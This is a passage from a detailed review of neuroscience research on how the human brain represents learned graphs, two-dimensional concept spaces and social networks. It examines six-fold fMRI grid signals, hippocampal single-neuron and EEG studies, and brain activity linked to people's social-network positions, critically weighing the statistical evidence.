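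The most informative experiment would apply both methods to the same people. If participants learned two lattices with identical links, researchers could test for matched positions and for shared variation in one set of scans. If the entorhinal cortex showed an effect only in the second test and the medial prefrontal cortex showed one in both, the difference between the regions would be due to how they code the graphs, not to sensitivity or training.

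### The retrosplenial complex

*Global structure of new relational knowledge networks is represented in retrosplenial complex* (2026) proposes another split between brain areas, in which the retrosplenial complex, an area towards the back of the brain's inner surface, represents a network's global structure and the hippocampus represents the distance between nodes. The paper starts by observing that in most bodies of knowledge, some nodes have many more links than others. Its "global structure" may therefore have more to do with how well connected a node is than with smooth patterns across the whole graph.

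The claim is surprising for newly learned networks, given findings on physical places. *Hippocampal and Retrosplenial Goal Distance Coding After Long-term Consolidation* reports that the retrosplenial cortex tracked the distance to a goal when people navigated a familiar environment from memory, but not when they had learned the environment only in the preceding days. If the region does represent new abstract networks, either it learns their overall structure sooner than it learns distances, or it learns abstract networks at a different rate from places.

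## Six-fold fMRI signals in two-dimensional concept spaces

Mark's results suggest that the entorhinal cortex treats a lattice much as it treats a room. If so, it may treat any set of things that vary along two dimensions the same way. Researchers have tested this with smells, other people's traits, possible actions and pictures of birds. They tested how the fMRI signal depends on the direction from one item to another, because a signal that comes from grid cells should repeat every 60 degrees. Most of the imaging studies described so far instead tested how the signal depends on the distance between two items.

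### Why the signal might repeat every 60 degrees

Rotating a grid cell's firing pattern by 60 degrees leaves its layout unchanged. Neighbouring grid cells share an orientation, even though they fire in different places. If the activity of the whole population depends on the angle between a person's movement and the grid, it must therefore repeat every 60 degrees. The simplest function that does so is

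$$y(\theta) = b_0 + b_1\cos 6(\theta-\varphi)$$

where θ is the direction of movement and φ is the orientation of the grid, an angle between 0 and 60 degrees that can differ from person to person. Researchers call the six directions in which the cosine peaks "aligned" and the six directions halfway between them "misaligned".

Symmetry allows this variation but does not guarantee it, because $b_1$ could be zero. It is zero in a simple model where each cell's firing rate is a constant plus three waves at 60 degrees to one another. On a long straight path, the waves rise and fall many times and average out, so the cell's mean rate is the same in almost every direction. The exception is a path exactly along one of the grid's axes, where one wave stays constant. Some cells then fire more than usual and others less, depending on where their fields are, but these differences cancel across the population.

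Mei, Wei and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Role of Landmarks and Travel Pauses* that average grid-cell activity should be roughly uniform across directions. Aligned grids alone are therefore not enough to produce a six-fold fMRI signal, and researchers disagree about what else is needed.

### Estimating the orientation and testing it

Doeller, Barry and Burgess introduced the analysis in *Evidence for grid cells in a human memory network* (2010), a study of people navigating a virtual environment. According to Barron and colleagues, the six-fold pattern appeared in the entorhinal cortex and in parts of the prefrontal, parietal and temporal cortex, and depended on running speed. *Grid-like Processing of Imagined Navigation* (2016) applied the same idea to people who moved between objects in virtual reality and also imagined doing so.

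The orientation φ is unknown, so the first step is to rewrite the cosine as a sum of two terms that a regression can fit:

$$b_1\cos 6(\theta-\varphi) = \beta_c\cos 6\theta + \beta_s\sin 6\theta$$

φ is estimated as one sixth of the angle of the point $(\beta_c, \beta_s)$. The size of the effect is $\sqrt{\beta_c^2+\beta_s^2}$, which is never negative, so pure noise also produces a positive value. Researchers therefore estimate φ from some scanner runs and check in the others whether the signal is stronger in aligned directions than in misaligned ones. If the estimate was only noise, the difference should average zero.

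This test requires a precise estimate of φ. If the estimate is off by an angle δ, the expected effect in the test data is $b_1\cos 6\delta$, so an error of 10 degrees halves the effect and one of 15 degrees removes it. The test can therefore easily miss a stable grid in a region with a noisy signal, such as the entorhinal cortex.

As a control, researchers repeat the analysis for four-, five-, seven- or eight-fold symmetry. Grid cells are not expected to produce these symmetries, but other influences might. For example, if people respond differently when only one of the two dimensions changes, the signal will repeat every 90 degrees.

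Another version of the test uses RSA and does not need an estimate of φ. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* (2023) explains the prediction that activity patterns should be more similar for two directions that differ by a multiple of 60 degrees than for other pairs.

### Birds with changing necks and legs

In *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code* (2016), Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens extended the analysis from physical space to a space of birds that differed in neck and leg length. As *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the task, participants first learned which bird shapes went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for another four, and chose the symbol that the bird would have reached. The direction of movement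 through this space was the ratio of the change in leg length to the change in neck length.

The fMRI signal had six-fold symmetry in a set of regions similar to those found in virtual navigation, including the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex. Its orientation was consistent across sessions within an hour of each other and sessions more than a week apart. This consistency is the strongest part of the evidence, because noise would not be expected to produce the same orientation a week later. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* that a stronger signal was also associated with more accurate choices.

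The whole-brain map of six-fold symmetry is less reliable. Its values were biased upwards, according to the notes with NeuroVault's *Figure 2*, an archived copy of the map. The researchers used the map only to choose regions, then tested whether the orientation from one scan predicted the signal in another.

Angles in a concept space depend on the choice of units. Experimenters decide how much extra neck counts as the same distance as a given amount of extra leg, and a participant's mental space may have different proportions. If the brain has a perfectly regular grid but stretches one dimension to 1.5 times the experimenters' scale, the six-fold part of the signal falls to 67% of its full size, assuming directions are spread evenly around the circle. If the brain stretches the dimension to twice the scale, the six-fold part falls to 21%, and the four-fold part is more than three times as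 large as the six-fold part. A positive result therefore suggests that people's mental proportions are close to the experimenters', but a negative result could occur just because the proportions differ, even if the brain has a regular grid.

### Inferences about people

*Map Making* (Park, Miller and colleagues, 2020) moved closer to graph learning by using separate items instead of continuous change. Participants learned how people ranked in competence and popularity from pairwise comparisons, one dimension per day, and never saw the two dimensions together. Even when only one dimension mattered for a decision, activity patterns in the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex and ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected the straight-line distance between people in the two-dimensional space. Liang and colleagues point out that activity in the precuneus instead followed the difference on the relevant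 dimension alone.

*Inferences on a multidimensional social hierarchy use a grid-like code* (2021), by Park, Miller and Boorman, added a test of direction. Participants learned the ranks of 16 people on two dimensions and then made decisions about pairs they had never compared. The signal in the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex had six-fold symmetry with respect to the direction of the line between the two people in this unseen space. Participants had never watched anything move along these lines, so a memory of particular sequences cannot explain the result. However, the ranks gave every person two coordinates, so the finding is evidence about lattices and not about graphs in general.

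Liang and colleagues looked for the same kind of code in a space of competence and trustworthiness, their measure of warmth. Two bars showed each person's values. Participants changed the bars to look for six people hidden in the space. They learned the space well enough to place the people on a map at the end, although they had not seen a map of it before. In the scanner, they watched the bars change for a second and imagined the change continuing.

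The researchers had usable data from 38 people. Their first search for six-fold modulation found eight regions, none of them in the entorhinal cortex, so they added four anatomically defined parts of it. They then used the orientation from each of these 12 regions to predict the signal in the rest of the brain. Only two orientations predicted anything:

- The orientation of the right frontal pole, at the front of the brain, predicted the signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the left entorhinal cortex.
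- The orientation of one part of the right entorhinal cortex predicted the signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the right temporal pole, but not in the entorhinal cortex itself.

Liang and colleagues call this partial evidence, which may overstate its strength. If 12 independent searches each had a 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 46% chance of at least one. The team also compared six-fold symmetry with the control symmetries in the same clusters they had selected for a six-fold effect, which biases the comparison towards six-fold symmetry. In two of the four sets of runs they used to estimate the entorhinal orientation, people's orientations clustered around similar angles. If grid orientations vary at random between people, this clustering suggests that something about the display or the task influenced the estimates.

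The missing result is also hard to attribute to the choice of analysis or to noise. A more targeted analysis and an RSA showed no entorhinal signal aligned with the region's own orientation either. The entorhinal data were noisier than the frontal pole data, but people with noisier data did not have weaker six-fold modulation. Unlike in the bird study, the strength of the signal was unrelated to accuracy in the scanner.

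### Actions, smells, words and emotions

In the tasks with birds and bars, the picture on the screen changes along with the position in the space, so a six-fold signal could partly reflect vision. *Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans* (Barnaveli, Viganò and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem. In virtual reality, 46 people learned five actions for each of two joysticks. The action on one joystick set the probability that a flying ball would land close enough to catch, and the action on the other set the probability that it would stay visible. The experimenters assigned actions to probabilities differently for each person, so the actions did not reveal the layout of the space.

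In the scanner, participants compared two combinations of actions by their likely outcomes. Entorhinal activity patterns were more similar when the directions of two comparisons differed by a multiple of 60 degrees (d = 0.34). The p-value of 0.011 is from a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would give about 0.02. Two-fold and three-fold patterns were not significant. The design allows fewer controls than the bird task because its directions came in steps of 30 degrees. With that spacing, a seven-fold pattern makes the same predictions as a five-fold one, and an eight-fold pattern the same as a four-fold one.

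Other studies have reported six-fold signals for mixtures of two odours and for newly learned words that refer to objects in a two-dimensional space. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) reports one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as people followed changes in how pleasant and how arousing an emotion was. The pattern carried over from changing faces to sequences of phrases, so it cannot simply reflect the appearance of the faces. But the study had only 18 participants, according to ScienceAlert's *The Human Brain May Organize Emotions Using a Hexagonal Grid*. Vowels may be an exception, since *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* reports activity without six-fold symmetry.

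### How grid cells could produce the signal

All these studies treat the six-fold signal as a sign of grid cells, even though a simple population of grid cells should not produce one. In *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024) simulated three possible explanations for the signal, each with 1,024 grid cells in a voxel.

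In the first explanation, some grid cells also respond to the direction of movement and prefer directions along the grid's axes. The second relies on adaptation. Movement along an axis activates a smaller set of cells more often, so those cells have less time to recover between firing fields and respond less. In the third, the cells in a voxel tend to fire in the same places, so the variation in their firing no longer cancels out across the voxel.

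All three explanations can produce a six-fold signal under ideal conditions, but its strength varies by orders of magnitude. Bin Khalid and colleagues favour the first, which also works for any kind of path. They found that the available data on cells neither clearly support nor rule out adaptation, and do not clearly support shared firing locations. A path that covers some directions more than others can also have a six-fold bias of its own.

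The explanation they favour requires the preferred directions of direction-sensitive grid cells to cluster around the grid axes. Reggio, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hexadirectional modulation of grid cell firing by firing rate adaptation*, examined 251 such cells from 15 rats and found no such clustering. Human cells could differ, but researchers have yet to demonstrate the clustering in people.

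Reggio and colleagues found more support for adaptation. They analysed about 1,400 grid cells from 24 rats and controlled for the animals' speed and location. The cells fired slightly less during movement along the grid's axes, and less when the animal had crossed another of their fields within the previous two seconds. Movement along the axes made such recent crossings more common, but by less than 2%. The researchers expect a stronger effect in human experiments, where people move in straight lines at a steady speed.

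In the preprint *Can grid cells produce hexadirectional signals?*, Almog, Navarro Schroeder and Doan propose a different explanation. In their analysis, direction changes the variance of grid-cell firing but not its average. If the fMRI signal is a nonlinear function of firing, this difference in variance becomes a difference in the average signal. For example, two cells with activity 1 and 1 have the same total as two with 0 and 2, but the squares add up to 2 and 4 respectively. They also report that direction-sensitive grid cells do not produce the signal in real recordings, and warn that the standard analysis can give false positives.

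| Explanation | Signal along the grid's axes | Effect of pauses between path segments |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that prefer directions along the axes | Stronger | None |
| Adaptation | Weaker | Makes the six-fold signal larger |
| Nonlinear fMRI response | Stronger or weaker, depending on the nonlinearity | Makes the six-fold signal smaller |

Researchers cannot use the direction of the effect to tell the explanations apart in ordinary fMRI data, because they estimate the grid's orientation from the same signal. A dip along the true axes looks the same as a peak along axes rotated by 30 degrees. Mei and colleagues made the predictions about pauses and are testing them in people navigating straight segments with turns in multiples of 60 degrees. They also expect the signal to depend on landmarks, which keep a person's sense of direction accurate.

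Another possibility is that each firing field has a slight six-fold shape, so that the population's response depends on the direction in which the field is crossed. Kerscher (2026), in *Grid-cell firing fields lack local sixfold symmetry*, found no more six-fold variation in the individual fields of 137 cells than in simulated circular fields. The cells all came from one rat, and the method could have missed a very weak effect.

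Adaptation and the nonlinear explanation both require movement across several firing fields in succession. This could happen when someone navigates a virtual room, or imagines a bird's neck growing for four seconds. It is less obvious that it happens when someone compares two people or two pairs of actions. For these explanations to apply there, the brain would have to represent the positions in between, one after another.

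Bin Khalid and colleagues also acknowledged, in response to a reviewer, that the human signal may be unrelated to grid cells. That possibility is most serious for the prefrontal cortex. Liang and colleagues note that researchers have found no significant evidence that neurons there have grid-like tuning, and suggest that the signal may instead reflect the region's connections with the entorhinal cortex.

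### Failed and successful replications

The clearest negative result comes from physical space, where the case for grid cells should be strongest. *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals* (Kransberg, Sjøli Bråthen and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study in which people watched movement through a virtual room while trying to remember where objects were. The entorhinal cortex showed no significant six-fold signal, even in younger participants. Signal strength was unrelated to memory performance, and processing the data differently did not produce a consistent effect. An earlier conference abstract, *Failure to replicate detection of grid-cell like representations in human fMRI* (Kransberg, Sneve and colleagues, 2025), described a similar task with 64 adults aged 18 to 78. It may report the same data, so it may not be independent evidence.

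Kransberg and colleagues suggest that passive movement may not be enough to elicit the signal reliably. A 2023 study, *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space*, makes that explanation less convincing. In it, 45 people retraced a path that they had watched someone else take. Their own navigation produced no significant entorhinal signal (one-sided p = 0.233), although the researchers had expected one. The paper instead links entorhinal grid-like codes to watching another person move.

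Positive results have continued to appear. According to *eLife*'s editors, *Spatially Periodic Computation in the Entorhinal-Hippocampal Circuit During Navigation* (2025) replicated the entorhinal signal in a perceptual space. It also found three-fold patterns in behaviour. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025) found the signal in the right posterior parietal cortex. When the task rotated the space, the signal rotated too, but more slowly than people's behaviour adapted, so it probably did not drive their first correct responses.

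*Stress Can Literally Make You Lose Your Direction* (Weiler, 2026) describes a study in which 40 men navigated a virtual meadow on two days, once after taking the stress hormone cortisol and once after a placebo. Cortisol made them less accurate and made the grid-like signal harder to detect. Manipulating the signal links it to navigation more directly than a correlation between people would, but cortisol affects much of the brain and could have changed accuracy and the signal independently.

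It is hard to judge how often the effect replicates, because a positive result can take many forms. The signal may appear in the entorhinal, prefrontal or parietal cortex, on one side or both, and may align with an orientation estimated from the same region or a different one, so two studies can both report a grid-like code without having found the same thing. A concept-space study with one preregistered region, one source for the orientation and one test would be more informative than another whole-brain search.

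### Clusters instead of a spatial code

Even if grid-like activity produces the signal, that activity need not come from a system for navigation. In *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models of concept learning* (2019), Mok and Love propose that the medial temporal lobe sorts all kinds of experience into clusters. Each new experience moves the most similar cluster slightly towards it. When experiences cover a two-dimensional area evenly, the clusters also spread out evenly and tend towards a triangular lattice. Grid-like responses then emerge in an open room or an evenly sampled concept space without a specifically spatial code.

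If clusters gather where there is most experience, uneven experience should make the lattice irregular and the six-fold signal weaker. A fixed spatial grid that measured distance in the same way everywhere would not change. Liang's participants spent more time near the six hidden people as training went on, so the clustering account could explain their weak result, but so could noise or a stretched mental space. A direct test would be to train two groups on the same birds, with one group seeing the whole space equally often and the other seeing mostly a few regions.

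Grid-like cells also fit the proposal that the entorhinal cortex encodes eigenvectors, since the eigenvectors of a lattice are waves. A spectral signature would require the smoothest waves to outweigh the finer ones, but a six-fold signal cannot show this because grids of every spacing have the same 60-degree symmetry. The test for six-fold symmetry cannot be applied to the community graph, where a link between two abstract images has no angle.

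A lattice that people learn from a random walk has angles, so researchers could apply the six-fold analysis to it. The lattice would need to be square, unlike the hexagonal ones that Mark and colleagues used. The links of a hexagonal lattice run in six directions, so a code for link distance would also repeat every 60 degrees.

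## Recordings from neurons, implanted electrodes and the scalp

fMRI cannot show what a single neuron learns about a graph. As *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* points out, researchers can usually record single neurons only in other animals, because the electrodes have to go into the brain. The main exception is people with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start. Some of these patients agree to take part in experiments, but their doctors choose the electrode locations for medical reasons, and the nearby tissue may not be healthy.

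### Neurons that come to respond to neighbours

Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024), in *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, recorded from 17 patients in 21 sessions. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes picked up 1,456 neurons, 546 of them in the hippocampus or entorhinal cortex. (Some of these "neurons" are really the combined signal of several cells that the researchers could not separate.)

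Many neurons in this part of the brain respond strongly to pictures of particular people. The researchers showed each patient about 120 pictures and picked six, all of people, that produced clear responses. They then assigned the six pictures arbitrarily to the nodes of a triangular graph, which has an outer node at each corner and an inner node in the middle of each side. Each inner node links to the other two inner nodes and to the two nearest corners, for nine links in total.

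Patients saw 121 pictures in random order, then six blocks of 121 that followed a random walk on the graph, then another 121 in random order. They judged whether each picture showed a man or a woman in the random blocks, and whether it was mirrored during the walks. No patient reported noticing a graph-like pattern, but in the final random block patients responded more slowly when a picture came after one it had never followed during the walks.

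Each neuron's preferred picture was the one it responded to most in the first block. During the walks, 97 neurons came to respond more to the neighbours of their preferred picture than to the other pictures. These "relational neurons" made up 16% of the neurons recorded in the hippocampus and 20% of those recorded in the entorhinal cortex, more than expected by chance in both regions.

The relational neurons also responded less and less to their preferred picture. Tacikowski and colleagues treat this as part of the learning, but some decline would occur even without learning, because chance helped make that picture's first response the largest. This problem does not affect the difference between neighbours and other pictures, because the neighbours were assigned arbitrarily.

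In the final random block, relational neurons still responded more strongly to neighbours than they had at the start (p = 0.018). This block is the fairest test because the researchers had not used it to select the relational neurons, and because a linked picture was no more likely to come next than an unlinked one. During the walks, activity left over from the previous picture could look like a response to a neighbour.

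An analysis of all 546 neurons, with no preselection, gave the same result. The researchers trained a classifier on the first block to identify the picture from the neurons' activity. In later blocks, it assigned less probability to the picture on the screen and more to that picture's neighbours. The probability it assigned to unlinked pictures did not change reliably. The difference between linked and unlinked pictures remained in the final block (p < 0.001). The 910 neurons in other regions showed no consistent sign of the graph.

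### Recovering the triangle

Any two unlinked pictures on this graph are two links apart, so these results could reflect memory for pairs alone. Tacikowski and colleagues therefore measured how much the neurons' responses differed between the two pictures in every pair. They compared these differences with three templates: link distance, straight-line distance in the drawing of the triangle, and what they call the successor template, which is exponential communicability with its sign reversed. The table gives the templates' values for each kind of pair, along with the distances in the plane of the smoothest eigenvectors of D − W, one of the graph's Laplacians.

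| Pair of pictures | Link distance | Straight-line distance | Communicability (higher is closer) | Eigenvector distance, D − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inner | 1 | 1 | 5.9 | 1 |
| Inner and outer, linked | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.69 |
| Inner and outer, not linked | 2 | 1.73 | 3.3 | 2.48 |
| Two outer | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 3.30 |

During the walks, the successor template fitted the neurons better than the other two. The researchers used rank correlations, so only the order of the pairs matters. The successor template's order differs from the straight-line template's only in that two inner pictures are closer together than a linked inner and outer picture.

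Inner pictures have twice as many links as outer ones, so they appeared about twice as often, and this greater familiarity could have made the responses to them more alike. Tacikowski and colleagues found no overall difference between responses to inner and outer pictures, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The result does not show whether the code is spectral. In the plane of the two smoothest eigenvectors of the transition matrix, the six pictures form exactly the triangle in the drawing, so a spectral code based on that matrix predicts the straight-line distances, which fitted less well. But a spectral code based on D − W predicts the same order as the successor template, which fitted best. A graph whose nodes all have the same number of links would avoid this ambiguity.

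In the final random block, the successor template still fitted the data (p = 0.043) and the other two did not. However, the successor template's advantage over the straight-line template was no longer significant (p = 0.08). The distinction between linked and unlinked pictures clearly persisted after the walks, but the evidence that the finer pattern also persisted is weaker.

The map also combines neurons from all the patients, with an average of 26 neurons per session, so it does not show that any one patient's neurons represented the whole graph. There are only 120 distinct ways to place six pictures on this graph, so the reported p-values below 0.0001 make sense only if the random shuffles differed between sessions.

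Five more patients saw pictures from a diamond-shaped graph in which some pictures were three links apart. Late in learning, relational neurons in the hippocampus responded more to pictures two links from their preferred one than to pictures three links away. This is better evidence against an explanation based only on memory for pairs, although it comes from only 221 neurons across all the regions recorded.

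Hippocampal neurons matched the successor template better during the walks (p = 0.043), and entorhinal neurons matched it better in the final block (p = 0.037). Tacikowski and colleagues suggest that the entorhinal cortex holds a more stable, structural code. Testing whether that code is independent of the pictures would have required a second graph with different pictures, as in the fMRI studies of shared structure.

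### Replay during breaks

Pictures in the experiment appeared seconds apart, but connections between neurons change most readily when the cells fire within a few tens of milliseconds of each other. Replay could bridge this gap. In rodents, place cells fire in sequence as the animal runs, then repeat that sequence much faster during rest or sleep.

Tacikowski and colleagues looked for replay in the breaks between blocks, when no pictures were on the screen. They took sets of three neurons whose preferred pictures formed a path on the graph, and found moments when the second and third neurons both fired within 30 ms of the first. They counted a set as a replay if its neurons tended to fire in the order of the path. The proportion of such sets rose as patients learned (p < 0.001), while the proportion in which the third neuron fired before the second did not change significantly.

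A simpler process than replay could produce the same order. If learning strengthens the connections between neurons for neighbouring pictures, activity will tend to spread from one picture's neuron to its neighbour's before reaching that of a more distant picture. The order would then reflect what the patient had learned about the graph without replaying any particular path. Longer sequences would be stronger evidence of replay, but they are hard to find with so few neurons per patient.

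In a later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded from 1,415 neurons in patients who had learned a story about specific people or things. Neurons for those concepts became active together during deep sleep, particularly during ripples, which are brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. The order in which they fired did not match the order of the concepts in the story.

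Niediek and colleagues propose that human concept neurons differ from rodent place cells because their tuning exists before learning starts. That should also apply to Tacikowski's neurons, which the researchers selected for their existing preferences. Both results could still be correct, because a story has one order, while a random walk repeats short paths many times in both directions. Sleep may also differ from short waking breaks. Recording the same patients during breaks and the following night would help separate these possibilities.

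Ripples may matter for abstract structure even if they do not preserve the order of events. Xiao, Wang and colleagues recorded from 42 patients who learned how objects ranked on separate features and then inferred relations between combinations of those features. Ripple activity during rest after learning predicted grid-like codes in the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex when patients later made the inferences. The recordings measure electrical activity rather than blood oxygen, so they avoid some of the doubts about six-fold fMRI signals. But the task used a two-dimensional space rather than a graph learned from a sequence.

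### A weak match to the maximum-entropy estimate

*Neurophysiological Evidence for Cognitive Map Formation during Sequence Learning* (Stiso, Lynn and colleagues, 2022) tested the maximum-entropy model with larger electrode contacts, which record the combined voltage of many cells. Thirteen patients took part, and 11 of them had usable recordings. They made 1,000 key presses on a graph of ten nodes, each with four links. Some learned a graph with two communities of five nodes, and others learned a ring lattice.

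The researchers estimated each patient's β from response times and used it to calculate the blurred transition matrix they expected the patient to have learned. They then measured how much the voltage at each contact differed between the ten stimuli. A contact counted as a match if these differences fitted the blurred matrix better than they fitted the true transition matrix, and better than at least 95 of 100 shuffled datasets fitted the blurred matrix.

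Only 46 contacts (5.0%) passed, and Stiso and colleagues expected a false-positive rate close to 5%. The share was similar when they aligned the recordings to the key press (3.9%) or to the middle of each trial (5.7%). These totals give no evidence that the brain represents the blurred matrix.

The researchers concentrated on regions with more matches than expected, such as the amygdala, where three of 11 contacts passed. A single region of that size would produce three or more false positives only about 1.5% of the time, but the analysis covered more than 40 regions. In the hippocampus, the paper's table lists two matches among 51 contacts. (The text says four, but the percentage it gives corresponds to two.)

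When Stiso and colleagues plotted the activity from the matching contacts in two dimensions, the two communities separated almost perfectly. They had selected those contacts for resembling a matrix that contains the communities, so this separation was likely whether or not the brain encoded them. The patients did not reliably slow down when moving between communities (p = 0.36), although a comparison group tested online did. The study may have had too few patients, too little learning or both, so it provides little evidence for or against the model.

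### The next community in scalp recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage with electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery and can follow changes within milliseconds, but the skull blurs the signal and each electrode picks up activity from a large part of the brain. In *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries*, 34 students watched 1,400 images from a random walk on the 15-node community graph, then marked natural breaks in a second sequence.

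The second sequence also included crossings that had been impossible before. To create them, the researchers temporarily swapped the images at two linked boundary nodes with interior images from the same communities. Participants marked a break at 19% of learned crossings, 18% of novel ones and 14% of other transitions. They responded more slowly at the novel crossings, so they had learned something about individual links as well as communities.

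In the most informative analysis, the researchers trained a classifier to tell apart brain activity for interior images from two of the communities, then applied it to the boundary images of the third. Each of these boundary images links to one of the first two communities, and the classifier favoured that community between about 250 and 450 ms after the image appeared. Averaged over the whole presentation, the effect was tiny but consistent across people (p < 0.001). Given one random trial linked to each community, the classifier would rank them correctly 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

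The signal is unlikely to be activity left over from the neighbouring community, because it was stronger when participants had spent longer in the current one. It was also absent for interior images shown just before a boundary image. The researchers interpret the signal as a prediction of the next community. But a random walk crosses each border equally often in both directions, so the brain could just as well be recalling what had previously come before the boundary image.

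Either way, a spectral code predicts this signal, while a simple community label does not. The spectral code places interior images of the third community midway between the other two communities, and the third community's boundary images about a quarter of the way towards the community they link to. A memory for individual links would produce a similar shift. The researchers tested for this by checking whether activity for a boundary image was especially similar to activity for the image across the border. It was about as similar to activity for an interior image from the neighbouring community (0.394 for the image across the border against 0.392 for the interior image). This favours a more general code, although the signal is so weak that the test could easily have missed a difference.

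The researchers also compared interior images three steps apart, which controls for time. In the 32 people in this test, the average correlation between activity patterns was 0.35 within a community and 0.29 across a learned border (p = 0.02). Across novel borders it was 0.31, which did not differ significantly from either. If the patterns reflected only which community an image belonged to, both kinds of border should reduce similarity equally. The data are compatible with an equal reduction, but also with no reduction at novel borders. Novel crossings made up less than 5% of transitions, so there was little data for this comparison.

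The P300, a voltage change about 300 ms after an event, is usually larger when the event is unexpected. Here it was larger at learned crossings than at novel ones, which is harder to explain by surprise alone. Its average size at novel crossings did not differ from that at ordinary transitions, but people whose P300 was larger at novel crossings also marked more breaks there (r = 0.52). The P300 may reflect noticing a change of context, which not everyone did when the crossing was unfamiliar.

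### Are individual neurons tuned to eigenvectors?

Tacikowski's study, Stiso's study and the EEG experiment all compare similarities between items, and none of them tests whether a neuron's responses follow an eigenvector of the graph. A relational neuron responds to one picture and increasingly to that picture's neighbours. This makes its responses smoother over the graph, but a local bump of activity is not an eigenvector. On a ring, a neuron tuned to one of the smoothest eigenvectors would respond in a single wave around the ring.

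A population of neurons whose responses form local bumps can still have a spectral signature. If the bumps are broad and cover the ring evenly, the smoothest waves will account for most of the differences between items. Single-neuron recordings, unlike fMRI and EEG, could therefore show whether the brain builds such a code from bumps or from waves. Six pictures on a triangle are too few to distinguish the two reliably.

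The closest evidence for waves comes from monkeys. In *Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex*, Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri (2024) trained monkeys to move a joystick for the time needed to get from one landmark to another along a line, without seeing the landmarks in between. Neurons in the entorhinal cortex showed periodic activity as the monkeys did this. A wave-shaped code would produce periodic activity, but the spacing of the peaks matters. A neuron that peaks at every landmark has a constant pattern across the landmarks, so it carries no information about which one is which.

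Human recordings give conflicting evidence on whether neurons change their preferences. A conference poster, *Human single neurons in the medial temporal lobe encode inferred relational structures* (2024), describes patients learning an order such as A > B > C from neighbouring pairs. In preliminary results, neurons that responded to one item did not start responding to related items. Instead, other neurons began to respond to several adjacent pairs, but only in sessions where patients successfully inferred the order.

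Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) likewise found that largely separate neurons encoded pictures and context, among 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Their context came from a picture-comparison task, not from a picture's neighbours in a sequence, so the finding does not contradict Tacikowski's. But if graph structure also depends on neurons without a preferred picture, analysing only picture-selective neurons will miss part of the code.

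## Brain activity and people's own social networks

Everyone knows at least one large graph, the network of who is friends with whom. It differs from the graphs in the earlier experiments in ways that matter for the theory. Its links are friendships instead of permitted transitions, nobody experiences it as a random walk, and some people have many more links than others. Researchers also can't assign people to nodes at random, so brain activity that correlates with the network may reflect the friendships or something correlated with them.

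### Watching classmates on video

Parkinson, Kleinbaum and Wheatley (2017), in *Spontaneous neural encoding of social network position*, mapped the social network of 275 students and scanned 21 of them with fMRI. According to Curley and Ochsner's commentary, *Social networks in the brain* (2017), the students were taking an MBA and reported, for example, who they spent free time with and whose homes they had visited. In the scanner, the participants watched silent two-second videos of classmates who varied in their link distance from the viewer and in their eigenvector centrality, which is high for people whose friends are themselves well connected.

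Activity patterns followed eigenvector centrality in many of the regions that people use to work out what others are thinking, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. They followed link distance in temporal and parietal cortex, including an area that nearly coincides with one earlier research had linked to spatial navigation. Patterns in superior temporal and supplementary motor regions followed a third measure, constraint, which is low for people who connect otherwise separate groups. That result is exploratory because the researchers had not selected classmates to vary in constraint. None of these regions is the hippocampus or the entorhinal cortex.

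Eigenvector centrality is computed from the eigenvector of the adjacency matrix W with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvectors that separate parts of the network come after this one, and the measure doesn't use them, so it is not a spectral signature despite its name. Two equally central people in different cliques get the same score.

The distance result also concerns only how far each classmate is from the viewer, which is less than a map of the whole network. Two classmates who are each two links from the viewer count as alike even if they have never met each other.

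After the scan, participants rated their classmates on all three measures, and the ratings correlated highly with the real values. Parkinson and colleagues did not ask them to think about the network during the videos. Curley and Ochsner point out that participants may still have deliberately recalled what they knew about it, so the result does not show that the brain retrieves this knowledge automatically.

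### What else goes with network position

Familiarity is the most obvious alternative explanation, because students see their friends more often than they see strangers, and everyone sees the popular students often. Liking is another. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked centrality, among other things, and Curley and Ochsner describe this region as key to computing subjective value, so its activity might reflect how much people like a popular classmate.

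Popularity seems to show in people's faces. In *The Face of Social Networks*, Alt, Parkinson and colleagues showed 301 undergraduates photographs of 272 professional-school students they did not know. The undergraduates' guesses about how many friends each student had were related to the real numbers. A brain region that responds to facial traits could therefore appear to track centrality even in a viewer who knows nothing about the network.

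Friends also resemble each other. *Social network analysis for social neuroscientists* reviews evidence that people's brains respond more similarly to films the closer they are in a social network, with friends the most similar. Two friends' faces might therefore evoke similar patterns because the friends have similar interests or personalities, or because both faces evoke a shared context, such as the corridor where both friends live.

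Some of this similarity exists before people become friends. *Secrets of lasting friendships are hiding in the brain* reports that Parkinson's group scanned 41 graduate students as they watched 14 film clips, just before classes began. Students with similar brain responses tended to grow closer over time rather than drift apart, according to the abstract in National Affairs' *How relatable*.

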